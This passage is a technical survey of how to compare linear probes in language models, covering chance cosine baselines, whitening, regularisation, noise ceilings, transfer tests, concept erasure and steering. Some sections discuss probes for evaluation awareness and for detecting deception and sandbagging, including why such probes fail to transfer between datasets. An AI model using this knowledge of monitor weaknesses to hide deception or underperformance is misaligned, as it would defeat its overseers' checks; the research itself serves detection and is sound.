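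They also compared probes for the same task in networks with different seeds, and found angles of more than 80 degrees. For networks that started from the same seed but trained on slightly different data, the angles were about 60 degrees. Networks with different seeds have no common coordinate system, so entry 17 in one has no particular relation to entry 17 in another. The large angles therefore don't show that each seed leads to a fundamentally different encoding of, say, parts of speech. The depth at which the probes found the most information varied little between seeds.

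Even within one network, some pairs of tasks overlap more than others by chance. If two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have p and q dimensions, their average squared cosine is max(p, q)/d. *Keep It CALM* (2026) gives the equal-size case, k/d. The table applies the formula to BERT's 768 dimensions, assuming that each probe uses one fewer direction than it has classes.

| Tasks | Directions used | Typical cosine by chance | Corresponding angle |
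|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and question answering | 1 and 1 | 0.04 | 88° |
| Sentiment and parts of speech | 1 and 50 | 0.26 | 75° |
| Dependencies and parts of speech | 35 and 50 | 0.26 | 75° |
| Semantic tags and parts of speech | 68 and 50 | 0.30 | 73° |

Dependencies and parts of speech would therefore look about 13 degrees closer than sentiment and question answering even if no two tasks had anything in common. The difference may be smaller in practice, since the sparse probes may use fewer directions. The number of classes doesn't change during training, so the rise and fall in a given pair's overlap is a safer finding than the ranking of pairs.

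### How small is a small cosine?

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is the baseline for a cosine between two probes. A cosine of that size corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees, so almost any two unrelated directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular.

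Studies often call probes "near-orthogonal" when their cosines are much larger than chance would produce. Azizian and colleagues use the term for cosines below 0.5, although random directions in their 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in size. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) sets the limit at 0.16. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.16 is ten standard deviations from zero, which would be strong evidence of some overlap.

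That baseline assumes that a probe is equally likely to point in any direction, which is rarely true. Ying and colleagues found that the activations in their truth datasets had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Random directions within a 100-dimensional subspace have cosines of about 0.1, so a cosine of 0.16 would be unremarkable. Researchers therefore have to measure the right baseline for their own data.

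### One shift, two perpendicular probes

A network can respond to two properties in almost the same way even though the best probes for them are exactly perpendicular. Suppose a representation has two coordinates. Changing a sentence from present to past moves the average activation by (1, 0.2), and changing the subject from singular to plural moves it by (1, −0.2). The cosine between these mean shifts is

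(1 − 0.04) / (1 + 0.04) = 0.92

Now suppose the activations also vary for other reasons, with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. The researcher studies each property on its own set of sentences and holds the other property constant. The best linear probe is Fisher's discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean shift and Σ is the covariance of the noise. Here, this divides each coordinate of the shift by its noise variance. The tense probe is (1, 0.2/0.2) = (1, 1) and the number probe is (1, −1), so their cosine is 0.

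Most of the common shift lies in the noisy coordinate, so both probes give relatively little weight to that coordinate and more to the quiet one, where the two shifts differ.

These perpendicular probes still transfer. With normally distributed noise, the tense probe ranks a random plural sentence above a random singular one 70% of the time, compared with 78% for the number probe. On the number sentences, the two probes' outputs have a correlation of 0.71.

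The cosine also depends on which sentences the researcher uses. If tense and number both vary in the same balanced sample, each property adds noise for the other's probe. The angle between the probes then widens and their cosine falls to −0.30, although the mean shifts are the same as before.

### Six metacognitive properties

A similar contrast between mean shifts and probes appears in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent six properties of their own situation: evaluation awareness, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, computational effort, audience expertise and intentionality (whether to answer strictly or explore). For each property, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question with different framings. For evaluation awareness, one framing was "Your answer will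 be scored for correctness" and the other was "A friend is asking you this casually."

One study trained a linear probe for each property at every layer of five models, then compared the weights from each property's best layer. The largest cosine was 0.25, between evaluation awareness and intentionality in Qwen3-14B, and the average was below 0.06 in every model. The study also computed the mean shift for each property, and a single principal component explained between 68% and 97% of the variance in these shifts, depending on the model.

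Li and colleagues attribute the dominant component to a common signal that someone has modified the prompt. They argue that the probes find a separate direction for each property within this common structure, and that this confirms the six properties are structurally independent.

The two-coordinate example suggests another explanation: six similar shifts can produce nearly perpendicular probes if their common part lies in noisy directions. The small cosines would then mainly reflect the probes' low weights on those directions, and the network's responses to the six framings could still share most of their content. Testing the evaluation probe on the prompts about risk would help decide between these explanations. The study's transfer tests changed the questions but kept each property's own framings.

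The principal component is ambiguous too. Variance depends on squared length, so if one shift is ten times as long as each of the other five, a single component explains about 95% of the variance even when all six are perpendicular. Very different lengths are plausible here because activations tend to grow from layer to layer and the best layers differed. In Qwen3-14B, most properties peaked at layers 4 to 6, but audience expertise peaked at layer 18. Standard principal component analysis also subtracts the average of the six shifts first, which would remove any signal identical in all of them. Cosines between the mean shifts at a single layer would be more informative.

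Cosines between probes are also less reliable when the probes come from different layers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that having the same number of entries does not make directions from two layers directly comparable. Comparing them requires an explicit map from one layer to the other.

Poor probes also produce small cosines, because a probe that has learned mostly noise will be nearly perpendicular to any other probe's direction. The probes on Qwen3-0.6B averaged 63% accuracy, and none of their cosines exceeded 0.07. On Llama-4-Scout, the audience probe was right 43% of the time, below chance, and its cosine with every other probe was 0.00. The accuracies for Llama-4-Scout and the largest Qwen model are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the test sets contained only seven prompts.

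Li and colleagues give another argument for independence. They added all six probe directions to the activations at once and scored the model's answers for each property. Five of the six scores moved as predicted in the 30-billion-parameter model, and four did in the largest model. But if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of six would move as predicted in a given model 11% of the time, and in at least one of five models 44% of the time.

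### How regularisation changes the angle

Weight decay can move the angle between two probes almost anywhere between the angle of the best probes and the angle of the mean shifts. With squared error and a penalty of λ, the probe divides each coordinate of the shift by the noise variance plus λ, instead of the noise variance alone. The table applies this to the tense and number example. Ranking accuracy is each probe's AUROC on its own property, as a percentage.

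| Penalty λ | Cosine between the probes | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 77.8% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 77.2% |
| Very large | 0.92 | 76.8% |

The cosine rises from 0 to 0.92 while ranking accuracy falls by little more than one percentage point. A researcher who tunes the penalty for accuracy will therefore get an almost arbitrary angle. Reporting both the cosine and the accuracy over a range of penalties shows whether the conclusion depends on the penalty chosen.

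A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, known as L1, sets most weights to zero. If two entries carry the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the other. Azizian and colleagues used this penalty to train their sparse probes, which relied on mostly different entries for different tasks. These probes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, which spread their weight over many more entries. Several different sets of weights therefore work about equally well, and the entries that an L1 probe selects may be partly arbitrary.

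### One property in several perpendicular directions

A network can also encode a property more than once. If two entries of a representation both record tense, one probe can use the first entry and another the second. Both probes then classify tense perfectly, even though the cosine between their directions is 0.

Ying and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained a truth probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this. The procedure makes the directions perpendicular, yet each of the first five predicted truth with high accuracy in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading. If five perpendicular probes can all predict truth, then finding perpendicular truth probes for two domains is weak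 evidence that the domains have separate representations. Ying and colleagues therefore reject the argument that differences in probe direction count against a general truth direction.

Two nearly perpendicular subspaces can still arrange the same examples in similar ways. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so projections onto the two subspaces can be correlated. Comparing what the probes compute can reveal such cases. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap*, for example, supplements principal angles with a measure of how similarly two subspaces arrange the same examples.

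### Choosing an inner product

A cosine requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary rule multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it treats every entry of the representation alike. The idea of a linear representation doesn't require this rule, and as the discussion of whitening showed, an invertible linear map can change the cosine between two probes without changing their outputs. Yao and colleagues add that principal angles also depend on the coordinates, although such a map preserves the number of dimensions two subspaces share.

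The map also affects mean shifts and probes differently. If a matrix A transforms the activations, a mean shift δ becomes Aδ, but a probe θ must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ to give the same outputs. So although both are lists of d numbers, a cosine between a probe and a mean shift has no meaning until the researcher chooses an inner product. In the tense and number example, rescaling each coordinate so that its noise has variance 1 makes each probe point in the same direction as its mean shift. The cosine between the two properties is then 0.67 for both the shifts and the probes, instead of 0.92 for the shifts and 0 for the probes.

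Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend the covariance-weighted cosine that had predicted transfer between truth probes:

cos_Σ(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ · θ₂ᵀΣθ₂)

Here Σ is the total covariance of the test data, including the difference between the classes. They tested this cosine on 24 datasets about truth, gender and general language tasks, using three models and several layers. In every condition, a linear fit on this cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC on the test task. A fit on the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%.

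They also derived how AUROC relates to the weighted cosine. For balanced classes with normally distributed probe outputs, both depend on the distance between the class averages relative to the noise. When the best probe separates the classes very well, a weighted cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61, and 0.5 to about 0.79, so a cosine that seems modest can mean substantial transfer.

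The covariance between entries is essential, so standardising each entry separately is not enough. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used only the variance of each entry, the share explained on the general language tasks fell from 94% to 0.2%. The relationship also weakened for probes based on mean differences (79% explained) and in simulations with unbalanced or poorly separated classes.

The weighted cosine predicts transfer so closely that it adds little to a direct transfer test, and both need labelled data from the second task. Whitening the data first has a similar effect to weighting the cosine, but it can also create right angles by itself. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, whitening them with their own covariance makes them all equally distant from one another. Mean shifts computed from separate sets of examples are then perpendicular, whatever the network encodes. Estimating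 the covariance from many more examples than dimensions avoids this.

In some parts of a network, the cosine between two vectors can change without changing what the network computes. Yao and colleagues give the example of the query and key vectors in an attention layer, whose dot products determine how much one word draws on another. Multiplying the queries by a matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the angles within each set of vectors.

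### A ceiling and a floor

Noise in the training data can make even two probes for the same property look unrelated. Suppose a representation has 4,096 entries, each with a noise variance of 1, and past tense shifts the average activation by a distance of 4. A researcher estimates this shift twice, each time from 200 new past and 200 new present sentences. The noise in each estimate has an expected squared length of 4,096 × (1/200 + 1/200) = 41, compared with 16 for the true shift. The expected cosine between the two estimates is therefore about

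16 / (16 + 41) = 0.28

Each estimate, used as a probe, ranks 93% of past-present pairs correctly. In this setting, a cosine of 0.25 between the estimates for two different properties would mean that their true directions nearly coincide. Li and colleagues had 400 prompts per property, so their largest cosine of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two probes for the same property would agree.

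The remedy is to measure a ceiling and a floor with the same data and probes:

1. Divide the sentences into two halves and train a tense probe on each. The cosine between them, c₁₁, is the ceiling for tense. Do the same for number to get c₂₂.
2. Compare the tense probe from one half with the number probe from the other, so that their errors are independent. Average the two possible pairings to get c₁₂.
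3. Shuffle the labels and train probes on them with the same penalty. The typical size of the cosines between these probes is the floor. Control tasks that keep more of the labels' structure, such as a random label for each verb, give a stricter one.
4. Repeat with several random divisions of the data to see how much each figure varies.

If the errors are independent and nearly perpendicular to the true directions, dividing by the ceilings gives an estimate of the cosine without noise:

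c = c₁₂ / √(c₁₁ c₂₂)

Suppose the ceilings are 0.40 and 0.45, the floor is 0.03, and the cosine between tense and number is 0.30. The corrected cosine is 0.30 / √(0.40 × 0.45) = 0.71. A researcher who saw only the uncorrected cosine might conclude that the properties are mostly separate. If a ceiling is close to the floor, the correction is unreliable and the probes are too noisy to support any conclusion.

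Some recent studies include parts of this procedure. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) resampled its data to check that each subspace was stable, and compared the result with random subspaces. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces as its floor. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of probe for the same behaviour, which gives a ceiling across training methods. If two methods give different directions for deception, a similar difference between the deception and sycophancy directions is not evidence that the model represents the two separately.

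For principal angles, the ceiling and floor must be computed from subspaces of the same sizes as those being compared, since larger subspaces overlap more by chance. Splitting the data can't rule out redundant encoding. If both tense probes consistently converge on one of two equivalent directions and both number probes converge on the other, the ceilings will be high and the corrected cosine will be close to 0, even though each direction carries both properties.

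## Checking the result by transfer and removal

Two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still produce similar outputs, so it helps to test the probes' behavior as well as compare their angles. In a transfer test, the researcher applies a probe trained for one property or setting to another without retraining it. In a removal test, the researcher removes the part of the representation that encodes one property, then measures the other property again. Neither test needs a joint probe. Both test whether the properties share directions, and removal while the network is running can also provide evidence that the network uses the same directions for both.

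### Four ways for a transferred probe to fail

Suppose a tense probe trained on news reports gives past-tense sentences a score of +5 and present-tense sentences −5, with negligible noise. The researcher applies it to sentences from novels, and the table shows four possible outcomes. The probe is logistic, so it turns a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the sentence is in the past tense. For the last column, the researcher uses some labelled sentences from the novels to fit two numbers, a and b, and replaces each score s with a·s + b.

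| Scores in the novels | Accuracy | AUROC | Bits per label | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 points higher | 50% | 1 | 7.2 | 100% |
| One tenth as large | 100% | 1 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Reversed | 0% | 0 | 7.2 | 100% |
| Unrelated to tense | 50% | 0.5 | 3.6 | 50% |

The threshold is wrong in the first row, the scale in the second, and the sign in the third. The direction itself fails only in the last row. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a shifted threshold from a useless direction, but AUROC can, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the sentences. All four problems affect codelength, so a researcher who measures transfer in bits should refit a and b first.

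The same applies when the researcher uses a tense probe to predict subject number. As with cosines, the sign doesn't matter, so an AUROC of 0.2 is as much evidence of overlap as 0.8. The researcher again needs to balance the label combinations.

### Several kinds of uncertainty, or several thresholds?

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained linear probes to predict whether a language model would answer correctly, using 16 datasets of questions and programming tasks. A probe trained on one dataset usually did little better than chance on another, and most pairs of probes were close to perpendicular. The main exceptions were related datasets, such as three sets of mathematical word problems, where a probe trained on one set sometimes matched one trained on the target set. They concluded that models have several largely independent representations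 of uncertainty.

However, they measured transfer by accuracy, with the threshold learned on the original dataset. If a model's activations give higher scores to all programming tasks than to all trivia questions, a trivia probe could label every program "incorrect" and score near chance, even if it ranked the programs perfectly. Thresholds probably don't explain all of the failure, since correctness probes in other work also failed on distant tasks when judged by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Recomputing these results with AUROC would show how much of the failure remains. Many of the probes were also weak. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a probe's own dataset ranged from 58% to 76%, and cosines between noisy probes tend to be small whatever the model encodes.

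### Difficulty in 21 languages

Rank-based measures avoid the threshold problem. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, used one to test whether models represent a problem's difficulty the same way in different languages. They took about 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions, with difficulty scores based on how often people solve them, and had a language model translate them into 20 other languages. They then trained a linear probe for each language at every layer and tested each probe on all 21 languages. They kept all versions of a problem in the same split, so no probe was trained on any version of a test problem.

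For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between predicted and true difficulty averaged 0.82 within a language and 0.78 across languages, using the best layer for each pair. But the best layers for the two cases were very different. The last two columns show how much the correlation drops when probes tested within a language use the layer that is best across languages, and vice versa.

| Model (number of layers) | Best layer, same language | Best layer, across languages | Loss across languages at the same-language layer | Loss within a language at the cross-language layer |
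|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 30.1 | 15.7 | 0.190 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 24.1 | 9.2 | 0.226 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16) | 14.2 | 6.5 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 19.9 | 13.0 | 0.051 | 0.024 |

Probes from earlier layers transfer well to other languages. Probes from later layers do slightly better in the language they were trained on but transfer worse, especially in the two larger Llama models. A shifted threshold or a change of scale can't explain the worse transfer, because neither changes ranks. Civelli and colleagues conclude that models first form a common representation of difficulty and then refine it for each language.

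Part of the early transfer could come from the problems themselves, because numbers and formulas change little in translation. The researchers checked problem length, symbol density and the number of operators, and found average correlations with difficulty of only 0.10 to 0.32. It is therefore unlikely that any one of these features explains the transfer, though a probe could combine several. Either way, whether difficulty has a common direction depends on the layer, and testing only the layer where same-language probes work best would have understated how much the languages share.

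### Common directions that a probe doesn't find

A probe may also fail to transfer because it learned the wrong direction among several available. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes to detect deception in role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. A probe trained on the full role-playing activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.71 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Probes trained on the target data reached 0.94 and 0.87 using only the 100 principal components with the most variance in the role-playing data, so those components contained the information needed to detect both kinds of deception.

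They then used some of the target labels to search for the components on which a role-playing probe would transfer best. With about 15 components, the probe's AUROC rose to about 0.93 on insider trading and 0.83 on sandbagging, although its weights still came only from role-playing data. The components with the most variance and those with the largest weights in the original probe both worked much less well.

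This search is weaker evidence of sharing than it may seem, because two unrelated directions agree in sign on about half of 100 components, and a search guided by target labels can keep the components where they agree. Testing on held-out examples doesn't prevent this. The more convincing result used no target data. A language model rated how general the contrast seemed between the examples that activated each component most and least. Probes on the 19 top-rated components reached 0.88 on insider trading but only 0.66 on sandbagging.

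Mahadik and Skapars (*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, 2026) also chose the subspace without using labels from the test datasets. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B to play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and kept the first three principal components of these averages. Probes trained on these components alone transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than probes trained on the full activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Components from a mixture of deceptive and sycophantic characters also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy.

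Using only three dimensions may help just by reducing overfitting, since some training sets had only 84 to 160 examples. A fair control is therefore a random three-dimensional subspace. But both studies show why failed transfer is poor evidence that two settings have no direction in common. Training a probe in one setting does not favor a direction that also works in the other.

### When another attribute's probe predicts better

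Successful transfer can be just as hard to interpret. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) fitted regression models to predict numbers, such as a person's birth year or the year they started working, from a language model's activations. It used partial least squares, which finds a few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the target number. The paper then applied each regression model to the other attributes. The regression model fitted to the start of work predicted birth year better than the one fitted to birth year itself.

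They infer that the language models don't clearly separate these attributes. But in a larger sample of 8,094 people, birth year and start of work had a rank correlation of 0.98, so almost any probe for one would predict the other. To control for this, Takagi and colleagues computed partial correlations. For predictions Ŷ, a target Y and another attribute Z, the formula is

r(Ŷ, Y | Z) = (r(Ŷ, Y) − r(Ŷ, Z) r(Y, Z)) / √((1 − r(Ŷ, Z)²)(1 − r(Y, Z)²))

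In Llama-3.1-8B, the start-of-work model still had a partial correlation above 0.4 with birth year, but one below 0.2 with the start of work. The birth-year model tracked its own attribute more closely. The researchers conclude that Llama-3.1-8B encodes birth year more strongly and that its representation of the start of work is entangled with birth year.

With labels this strongly correlated, though, small errors have large effects. Suppose a probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.90 with birth year and 0.88 with the start of work. The partial correlations are then 0.40 and −0.02, so a gap of 0.02 between the raw correlations looks like a clear difference. The results for places are more reliable, because area and population have a correlation of only 0.57. The population model had a partial correlation above 0.7 with population and below 0.3 with area. The area model was less specific.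 Its partial correlations were below 0.6 with area and above 0.4 with population.

The prompts may also explain some of the transfer. The researchers tested the start-of-work regression on birth year using activations from the question "In what year was [name] born?" The regression may have found a direction for whichever year the language model is about to give, rather than for the start of work. With only the name as the prompt, the average correlation across attributes fell from 0.25 to 0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the question can't account for all of the transfer.

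### Cross-neutralisation

An early removal test for joint encoding was cross-neutralisation, which Starace and colleagues applied in 2023 to parts of speech in RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. The test has three steps:

1. Train a probe to label words with their part of speech.
2. Average the representations of all the words that the probe labels as, say, auxiliaries ("has" in "has chased"). This average is the category's centroid.
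3. Subtract the centroid from the representations of another category, such as verbs, and run the same probe on them again.

Subtracting the auxiliary centroid lowered accuracy on verbs by 53% relative to its original level, while subtracting the verb centroid lowered accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%. Adverbs and adjectives affected each other more evenly, with drops of 21% and 29%. Subtracting the determiner centroid changed accuracy on nouns by only 2%.

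Overlap between two directions is symmetric, so it can't explain the difference between 53% and 11%. For example, suppose the verb centroid is (2, 0) and the auxiliary centroid is (3, 3). The probe labels a word an auxiliary if its second entry is above 1.5. Otherwise, it labels the word a verb if its first entry is above 1. Subtracting the auxiliary centroid from a typical verb gives (−1, −3), which the probe no longer labels a verb. Subtracting the verb centroid from a typical auxiliary gives (1, 3), which the probe still labels an auxiliary. Both categories use the first entry, but only auxiliaries also use the second.

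The asymmetry therefore suggests that the probe's decision about verbs depends on features that auxiliaries also have, and that its decision about auxiliaries depends less on features of verbs. This is a narrower claim than "verbs and auxiliaries share a representation", and even it assumes that the two centroids are of similar length, since a longer one moves the representations further.

As a baseline, the researchers subtracted random vectors, which left accuracy almost unchanged, so the probe does not fail after just any disturbance. The drop in accuracy after subtracting a centroid could still come from removing what all words have in common, because each centroid includes the average of all representations and a random vector does not. Subtracting the determiner centroid also lowered accuracy for several other categories, as one would expect if that common part mattered. Subtracting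 the overall average from each centroid first would remove this problem.

Cross-neutralisation moves one category relative to the probe's old thresholds and counts how many words cross them. It doesn't delete information, because if the researcher subtracted the same vector from every word and retrained the probe, the new thresholds would compensate exactly. Starace and colleagues caution that a small effect doesn't prove that two categories are separate.

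### Linear concept erasure

Erasure methods remove a property so thoroughly that even a retrained linear probe can't recover it. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a formula. For a representation h with mean μ and covariance Σ, it computes

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

The matrix Σ^(−1/2) whitens the representation. P picks out the component along the difference between the two class averages in the whitened coordinates, and Σ^(1/2) converts it back to the original coordinates before the subtraction. Afterwards, both classes have the same average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when the class averages are equal. Among all linear methods that make them equal, LEACE changes the representation least.

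Deleting a trained probe's direction is not enough. In the noisy two-coordinate example from the previous section, the best probes for tense and number were (1, 1) and (1, −1), although the two properties shifted the activations in similar directions. The table shows how well retrained probes rank sentences after two kinds of removal.

| Removed | Tense (AUROC) | Number (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 78% |
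| The tense probe's direction | 70% | 78% |
| Tense, with LEACE | 50% | 72% |

Projecting out the tense probe's direction doesn't affect number at all, but this is weak evidence that the properties are separate, because a new probe can still read tense fairly well. When LEACE removes tense completely, number loses some of its signal. The cosine between the properties after whitening is 0.67, so the squared distance between the number classes falls by 0.67², or 44%.

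Such a loss can be hard to see in the accuracy of near-perfect probes. If the number classes were far enough apart for 99.9% accuracy, the same overlap would lower accuracy only to 98.9%. The researcher should therefore compare the distances between classes, or the codelengths, as well as the accuracies.

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase truth in one domain at a time, such as definitional or ethical truth, and then retrained their probes. Probes for the remaining domains still scored perfectly on their own data, so none of them depended on what LEACE had removed. However, some no longer transferred to certain other domains, which suggests that some truth directions are shared by several domains but not all. When the researchers fitted a model of the overlaps, it gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains.

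### Erasure with correlated labels

When two properties have correlated labels, erasing one can damage the other even if they are represented separately. In the correlated sample from the first section, tense is h₁, number is h₂, and the two labels agree in 90% of sentences. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each coordinate, a tense probe that reads only h₁ is right 98% of the time.

In this sample, plural sentences differ from singular ones in both coordinates, because most plural sentences are also in the past tense. LEACE removes the whole difference between their averages, (1.6, 2), leaving only the combination h₁ − 0.8h₂. Without noise, past sentences then have values of 0.2 for plural subjects and 1.8 for singular ones, and present sentences have values of −1.8 and −0.2. Most sentences are now close to the threshold, and tense accuracy falls to 66%. Erasing number in a balanced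 sample would leave tense accuracy at 98%, so the drop comes from the sample's imbalance, though a researcher could easily mistake it for evidence of shared directions.

Grammatical number hasn't disappeared either, since the remaining coordinate still ranks 96% of plural–singular pairs correctly among past-tense sentences. He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable when two yes/no labels are correlated. Any method that equalises the averages for one label, both overall and within each value of the other label, must also remove the linear signal for that other label.

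The researchers tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. Of these, 3,196 showed a collapsed lung and 1,423 showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Most images with a tube (1,253) also showed a collapsed lung. The researchers erased tube status from a medical image network's representations, once with ordinary LEACE and once with a variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs.

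| | Before | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear diagnosis probe's score by 0.176, but erasing within each diagnosis lowered it by only 0.042. About three quarters of the apparent overlap therefore depended on how the researchers handled the correlation between the labels. The smaller figure is the better estimate for a test of sharing. But estimating it requires enough examples of every combination of labels, and each training set had only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

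The table also shows that neither method erased everything. Both remove only linear signals, and their guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. On face images, a linear probe for the erased attribute scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, while nonlinear probes still reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Even nonlinear erasure can damage properties other than the one it targets. In simulations in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), probes for the erased concept stayed at chance level. Variables independent of the concept remained almost perfectly recoverable, but a variable that depended on it became harder to recover as the dependence grew. The damage to a property therefore depends on how it is related to the erased property in the data, as well as on how the network arranges the two.

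### When an intervention shows shared use

These removals apply to stored representations, so they test only what a probe can decode. To test whether the network uses the same representation for several properties, the researcher has to change the activations while the network is running.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found directions in Llama-2-13B's activations that predict numerical attributes such as birth year, and added increasing multiples of each direction to the activations. Asked when Karl Popper was born, the unedited model gave the correct year, 1902. As the edit along one direction grew stronger, the answer changed to 1929, then 1957, 1968 and 2012. Edits in the opposite direction produced years in the 1880s. A similar edit changed the stated population of the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to as much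 as 7.5 billion.

These edits show that the model's answers depend on the directions. According to Takagi and colleagues, Heinzerling and Inui also found that editing one attribute had side effects on others, and they read this as a sign that the attributes are entangled. A shared direction could explain such side effects, but so could reasonable inference. If an edit changes someone's birth year to 2012, the model should also change the year they started working, even if it stores the two years separately. A side effect on something that birth year doesn't imply, such as the elevation of a town, would be better evidence of a shared direction.

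For tense and number, a suitable output is the choice between "was", "were", "is" and "are". Adding a tense direction should move probability from "were" to "are". If it also moves probability from plural forms to singular ones, the direction affects number too. The claim that the network uses a common direction is much stronger if the experiment includes the following:

- **Balanced training data.** Otherwise the tense direction may contain part of a separate number direction.
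- **A split direction.** The researcher divides the tense direction into the part that lies in the number subspace, after whitening, and the rest. If the network uses a common direction, the common part should change both outputs, and the rest should change mainly tense.
- **Both kinds of steering.** Adding a number direction should also affect tense, at least through the common part.
- **Matched controls.** Random directions of the same length, and directions for an unrelated property, should have much smaller effects on both outputs.
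- **Removal as well as addition.** A large added vector can push the activations outside their normal range. Deleting the common part on ordinary sentences tests whether the network relies on it in normal operation.

The effect of steering also depends on which answer the model initially favours. When Ying and colleagues steered with truth directions, the effects were largest on questions where the model was already confident in the right answer and minimal where it initially favoured the wrong one. An experiment that used only questions the model gets wrong would therefore have shown almost no effect. Most of the improvement came from making the wrong answer less likely.

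A removal with no effect is weak evidence against shared use, because the network may hold a second copy of the property in another direction, or later layers may compensate for the change. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and Heinzerling and Inui chose a window for their edits to counteract it. Before concluding that a direction has no role, the researcher should check that removing all linearly encoded information about tense, at every layer after the edit, changes the network's choice between "was" and "is".
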